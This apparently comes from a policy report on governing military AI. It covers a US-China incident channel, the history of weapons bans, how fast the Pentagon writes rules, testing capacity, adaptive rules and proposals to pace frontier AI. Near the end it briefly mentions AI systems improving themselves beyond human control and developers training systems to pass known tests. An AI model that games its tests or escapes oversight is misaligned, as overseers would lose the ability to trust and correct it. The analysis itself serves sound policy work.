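In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same but says "AI incidents". Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither measure includes verification or enforcement. Both are confidence-building measures,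 which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

A channel could still prevent a serious mistake. American and Chinese experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Earlier in the year, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, written with the help of AI, that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes this account to CNN. A call to Beijing might have exposed the error, though officials would have been reluctant to warn a ship they suspected of smuggling.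 If drone boats clashed, the shooting would probably stop before anyone called, but a call could keep either side from sending more ships.

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had yet said who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should follow an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said it would cover serious incidents involving each side's own models, which might not include a drone straying across a border.

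The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up in 1987 under an agreement with the Soviet Union to exchange arms control notices around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) objects that those notices concern a government's own actions, whereas companies hold most of the facts about advanced AI. The objection is weaker for weapons, which armed forces control themselves. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels, including talks between the United States and China on safety at sea, to cover military AI. They also want shared definitions, procedures for giving notice and a joint review after each incident.

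A crisis call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can set thresholds and authorise a response, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The two sides also need to send people with similar expertise. At talks on military AI in Geneva in 2024, American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

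### Armed groups with cheap drones

No agreement between states will stop an armed group from buying cameras, motors and small computers. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. They used satellite navigation to reach fixed coordinates and did not select their own targets, but software that selects targets is now cheap. Russia suggested that an advanced state had helped the attackers, and the Pentagon denied involvement. A government that wanted to evade a treaty could supply such a group and deny doing so.

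Armed groups can also undermine a bargain between states that would otherwise hold. In the stag hunt above, when the rival keeps human control, a state scores only one point more by keeping it too than by automating. If autonomous weapons were worth an extra one and a half points against armed groups, each state would do better to automate whatever its rival did, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

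An exemption for defences would remove much of this pressure, because an army could automatically shoot down a group's drones without fielding weapons that hunt people. Gubrud and Altmann would allow supervised defences against incoming projectiles where people are too slow to respond. Their treaty would also forbid states to transfer autonomous weapons. Governments could enforce that ban most easily on complete weapons and military explosives, since most other parts are ordinary consumer goods.

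## Whether rules and institutions can keep pace with the technology

In May 2014, when governments first met at the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons, few armies had anything like the weapons those governments were worried about. By 2026 Russia reportedly had drones that could pick their own targets with a $100 computer, and the CCW still had no binding rule on such weapons. This is a standard example of the pacing problem, in which law falls behind technology. The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some rules stop fitting the technology, and some new risks have no rules at all.

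David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described a related problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Autonomous weapons have moved a long way from the first situation towards the second. In 2013 an opponent of a treaty could fairly say that nobody knew how such weapons would behave in war. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 provided some evidence, but by then a large programme was under way. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million and, according to CSIS, requested roughly $54 billion for it for 2027, about 240 times as much.

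Pessimists conclude that rules on military AI are hardly worth writing. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Military AI changes within months.
2. Governments take years to agree on a rule and enforce it.
3. A rule written for one generation of technology does not fit the next.
4. So a rule on military AI will be out of date by the time it applies.

Software can change within months, but most of the proposed rules concern what a commander must know about a weapon's use, which changes more slowly. The Israeli Harpy was already hunting radars by itself in the early 1990s, and a commander who releases a much more capable drone today still has to know what it may attack, where and for how long. The concern that rules will fall behind is better founded for planning software, because a new language model may produce different advice from the one it replaces.

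### Slowness or disagreement

Past treaties give some idea of how long governments take.

| Weapon | First serious proposal | Agreement | Entry into force | Years to agreement | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1986, by Sweden and Switzerland | October 1995 | July 1998 | 9 | 12 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1992, by a campaign for a total ban | September 1997 | March 1999 | 5 | 7 |
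| Cluster munitions | 1974, by Sweden and other states | May 2008 | August 2010 | 34 | 36 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013, by campaigners and a UN investigator | None by December 2026 | None | 13 so far | 13 so far |

How long a weapons ban seems to have taken depends heavily on the starting date chosen. The ban on cluster munitions took only five years counting from the campaign coalition of 2003, and the ban on mines took more than 20 counting from the expert talks of the 1970s.

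Landmines and cluster munitions changed little while diplomats argued about them, so the delays had little to do with the pace of technology. Willing states produced both treaties quickly once they left the consensus talks. In October 1996, Canada invited other governments to negotiate a mine ban, and they had a text 11 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, and that text took 15 months. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

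All three did join a weaker protocol on mines, which the CCW's parties had agreed in May 1996. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, uses that protocol as its model and argues that regulating autonomous weapons would work better than banning them. The mine protocol is good evidence that large powers will accept limits on a weapon they want to keep. But in November 2026 Russia would not accept even a mandate to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons.

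Jurist traces that impasse to a dispute over whether existing law is enough. More frequent meetings would not have settled it, and no new model had made the draft text outdated. So disagreement among powerful states explains the missing treaty better than slowness does. But the delay also gives governments more reason to refuse a treaty, because their armies use the time to buy weapons and train people to use them.

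### Which bans lasted

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed to stop dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. That wording covered aeroplanes four years before the Wright brothers flew one. William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for the time limit because he thought future aircraft might strike accurately enough to shorten wars and save lives. Governments renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany and Russia stayed out. An Italian pilot dropped grenades on Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. The ban's wording had kept pace with the technology, but the main powers no longer wanted the ban once aircraft looked useful.

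The rules for submarines were clear, and states agreed them when the weapon was already well understood, but states still broke them in the Second World War. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. More than 40 states, including Germany, accepted it. On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, killing more than 100 people. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

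A submarine that surfaces to warn a ship gives up concealment, its main advantage, and it has no room for survivors. Requiring every drone to stay in contact with an operator would impose a similar sacrifice on an army under heavy jamming. Limits on where and when drones can attack, and on what types of target, would be less of a sacrifice.

The ban on blinding lasers has lasted 31 years, while lasers have become far more powerful. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. The Pentagon, which had resisted a ban, changed its policy in September 1995, weeks before states agreed to one. Few armies had blinding lasers in service, and bullets and shells could do the same job.

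Several scholars have tried to generalise from such cases. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, uses six criteria: a weapon's effectiveness, novelty, deployment, disruptiveness and notoriety, and whether medicine can treat the injuries it causes. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists about a dozen, including whether other weapons can do the same job and whether outsiders can identify violations. Crootof thought few of them favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reduce the question to whether states want a limit and whether they can make one work. They argue that states' desire for a limit depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems.

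CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers nuclear and chemical weapons as the best illustration of how a weapon's military value affects whether states will give it up. Nuclear weapons can kill far more people than chemical weapons, but nuclear-armed states value them too much to give them up. Most states gave up chemical weapons, which had much less military value.

By these criteria, a ban on weapons that target people has better prospects than a ban on weapons that target vehicles, because the public would find them more repugnant. But armies in Ukraine attack infantry with drones every day and may want to automate those attacks too. In a 2016 follow-up, Watts thought states were unlikely to accept specific rules on autonomous weapons soon, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. That forecast has held for ten years. The war in Ukraine is now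 reducing the uncertainty, and if it convinces armies that the weapons work, a treaty will be harder to get.

Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) adds that simple, complete bans have lasted better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. In war, each side suspects the other of going beyond what the rules allow, and then does so itself. This creates a difficulty for supporters of a treaty, because limits on area and time restrict armies less than a complete ban and so are more likely to be accepted by states, but rules of this kind have tended to break down under pressure.

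### How quickly the Pentagon writes rules

A single military can change its own rules without anyone else's agreement. The Pentagon does some things noticeably faster than others, which suggests that governments are not slow by nature.

| Rule or institution | Key dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, full rewrite | Issued 21 November 2012, rewritten 25 January 2023 | Ten years |
| Directive 3000.09, next update | Ordered 5 June 2026, due 3 September | 90 days allowed; nothing public after six months |
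| Common standard for assessing AI models | Ordered December 2025, due June 2027; first assessments due January 2028 | Two years to the first assessments |
| Guidance on AI-assisted software development | Signed 31 August 2026, in force 8 September | Eight days |
| Counter-drone guidance | Reported 2 October 2026, corrected by 10 November | Under six weeks |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced 30 September 2026, partly working by 1 October 2027 | One year |

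The quick measures mostly help the military buy, build or use things. The counter-drone guidance, for example, is meant to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported its release, and *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version 39 days later. The guidance on software development took effect about a week after the Pentagon's chief information officer signed it (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In July Hegseth also created a post for a manager of unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

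The table is evidence that large institutions can move quickly. In fairness to the Pentagon, a testing standard is harder to write than an order, and Congress set the two-year timetable for assessing models.

No military seems to publish how often it updates its drones' software, so nobody can compare that cycle directly with the directive's. The Pentagon has been more open about language models. A strategy memo that Hegseth signed in January 2026 set a goal of using new models within 30 days of their public release. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memo's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the Pentagon switched models only twice a year, it would go through about four between Congress's order and the first required assessments.

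Software can also outgrow a rule through a series of small changes. Delta, the system Ukraine uses to coordinate its drones, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, it grew one application at a time, adding live video that AI analyses and tools to tell friend from foe. Lawyers reviewing the map in 2016 would have found little to worry about, and there may never have been a later change that clearly called for another review.

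The directive has held up better than pessimists would predict. The Pentagon issued it in the same autumn that a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the current boom in AI. In 2022 Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision, still thought the directive's basic approach "remains sound" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision added nine pages, mostly to help developers through the process, with a flowchart and a working group (Breaking Defense, 2023). The approach has lasted partly because the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to go out of date. The directive's scope is more dated, because it leaves out the planning software that militaries now use heavily.

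### Who does the checking

Somebody has to apply each rule to every new weapon and every new version of that weapon. The Pentagon's operational-testing office, which Congress created in 1983, oversees the services' weapons tests and reports on them independently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46.

The office oversees more than 200 programmes. If each of its 46 employees works 220 days a year, it can give each of 200 programmes about 50 working days a year. That is roughly four days per update for a weapon whose software is updated monthly, or one day if the updates are weekly. The services' own testers do most of the testing, but the office provides most of the scrutiny from outside the service that wants the weapon.

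The proposed two-thirds cut to the office's funding would come on top of this. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft would also require the office to check autonomous weapons "against adaptive adversaries". Such tests need skilled people to play the enemy each time, because earlier results cannot be reused.

Military lawyers review weapons and advise commanders on targets. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. That September the Pentagon approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. Lawyers hearing immigration cases are not available to review weapons or targets, though nobody has shown that this has delayed a weapons review. The dismissals may also make the remaining lawyers more hesitant to object.

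Staff who specialise in preventing civilian deaths have become scarcer too. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close a centre it had opened two years earlier to help commanders with this work, and Central Command's staff for it had reportedly been cut before the Minab strike. Senator Gallego asked in June whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone working full-time on civilian harm while it developed and tested weapons. The answer would be an easy measure of the group's capacity for this work, since its requested budget could pay for thousands of such staff.

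The Autonomous Warfare Command is already planning careers for the people who will use its machines, but there is no sign of a similar plan for testers. According to Vincent, the command's organisers gave themselves until 4 December to direct the services on robotics career fields.

Congress has tried to build some capacity on its own initiative. Its defence act for 2026 created a steering committee on advanced AI, with the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs as co-chairs. Its tasks include a strategy for keeping "appropriate human decision-making" as AI improves. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and must meet only once a quarter, so it may meet just three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Its members already hold some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon and may leave the work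 to juniors. At the end of June there was no public sign that the committee had met, and it expires at the end of 2027.

The same act ordered the common standard for assessing AI models. The Pentagon must apply it to "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year. That threshold is poorly suited to targeting, because a program that proposes targets to 50 officers could do far more damage than a writing assistant with 50,000 users. It makes more sense for office software, where risk usually rises with the number of users.

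People who check these systems also need access to information about them. A tester who can only send a model questions will miss faults that the training data would reveal, and the supplier often holds that data. People outside government know even less. Congress is better placed because it receives an annual report on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and notices of waivers must be unclassified and give the reason and expected duration. But Basumallik and colleagues note that nothing requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

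### Rules that allow for change

A rule that names a component, such as a particular kind of neural network, will probably last only until engineers replace that component. Rules about conduct or effects last longer. The bans on balloons and blinding lasers show that even a rule about a weapon can stay relevant if it is worded well. The definition still has to cover the software that makes the decision, as CSIS argues. Just Security favours updating the directive's existing definitions over replacing them.

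The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general rule with lists that states can change. It bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, and a separate annex lists the chemicals that inspectors watch most closely. After Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, states agreed in November 2019 to add that family of chemicals to the annex, and the change took effect the following June. The update was slow, taking effect 27 months after the attack, but the general rule had made the attack illegal all along. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise put its duties in the main text and its testing methods in an annex. The annex would need an amendment process that no single state could block.

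NSPM-11 puts Directive 3000.09 on a yearly review cycle for the first time. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was already drafted to adapt to new technology, so the main effect of yearly review may be to give officials more opportunities to change the directive, and they can loosen it as easily as tighten it. If each review had a 10% chance of removing a particular safeguard, and nobody restored it afterwards, the safeguard would have about a 65% chance of disappearing within ten years under yearly review, compared with 10% under a single review.

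The Pentagon could guard against this by making it harder to loosen the directive than to tighten it. For example, a single official could add a safeguard, but removing one would require the testing office's agreement and a published explanation. The House committee's version of the 2027 defence act would have allowed a year for the update instead of 90 days, giving reviewers time to look at test results before rewriting the rules. It would also have required procedures to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force.

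A weapon becomes legal when a prohibition lapses, as the balloon ban did, and illegal when a permission lapses, unless somebody acts. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules in a defence act could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. This would suit error thresholds and test methods, which go out of date. It would be risky for the basic duties, which could lapse during a deadlock like the one in July 2026, when both chambers' defence bills stalled.

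According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and limits any exception to one year. Oddly, no such limit applies to a waiver for an autonomous weapon that has skipped its senior review.

Reviewers can use incident reports to identify rules that have stopped working. The Senate committee's draft provides for collecting them, but people rarely report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots on behalf of the aviation regulator, which generally does not penalise a pilot for an accidental error reported promptly. A military version could be run from outside the command that uses the weapon. It could not offer immunity for war crimes, so reviewers would still need other ways to learn of some of the worst incidents.

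No military has enough testers to retest every update in full. The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, the maker of a device that uses AI can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application.

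For a drone, the plan might let engineers add pictures of camouflaged tanks to the training data as long as the new version passes a predetermined set of tests, such as telling tanks from market stalls under tarpaulins. Adding a new type of target would still need a full review. The tests would have to stay secret from the developers and change from time to time, or the developers would train the drone to pass them. This approach works well for routine updates, but it is less useful for a new language model, because even its maker cannot list in advance all the ways it will differ from the old one.

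### Slowing the technology down

Some people in the industry would rather slow AI development than make rules faster. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

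These proposals aim mainly at the danger that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can control them. They would also help with planning software that runs on the newest models, because testers would have more time with each version, though the gain might be small. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Even a 90-day wait is much shorter than the two years Congress allowed for the Pentagon's first assessments.

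Slowing frontier AI development would have almost no effect on small attack drones. Armies already have software that recognises a vehicle or a propane tank and runs on a cheap onboard computer. Anyone can download capable models and keep using them whatever the leading companies do. An army could also make its weapons considerably more autonomous without better AI, by removing the step in which an operator confirms the target. The Pentagon would still need people to test these drones and lawyers to review them even if every AI company stopped work.
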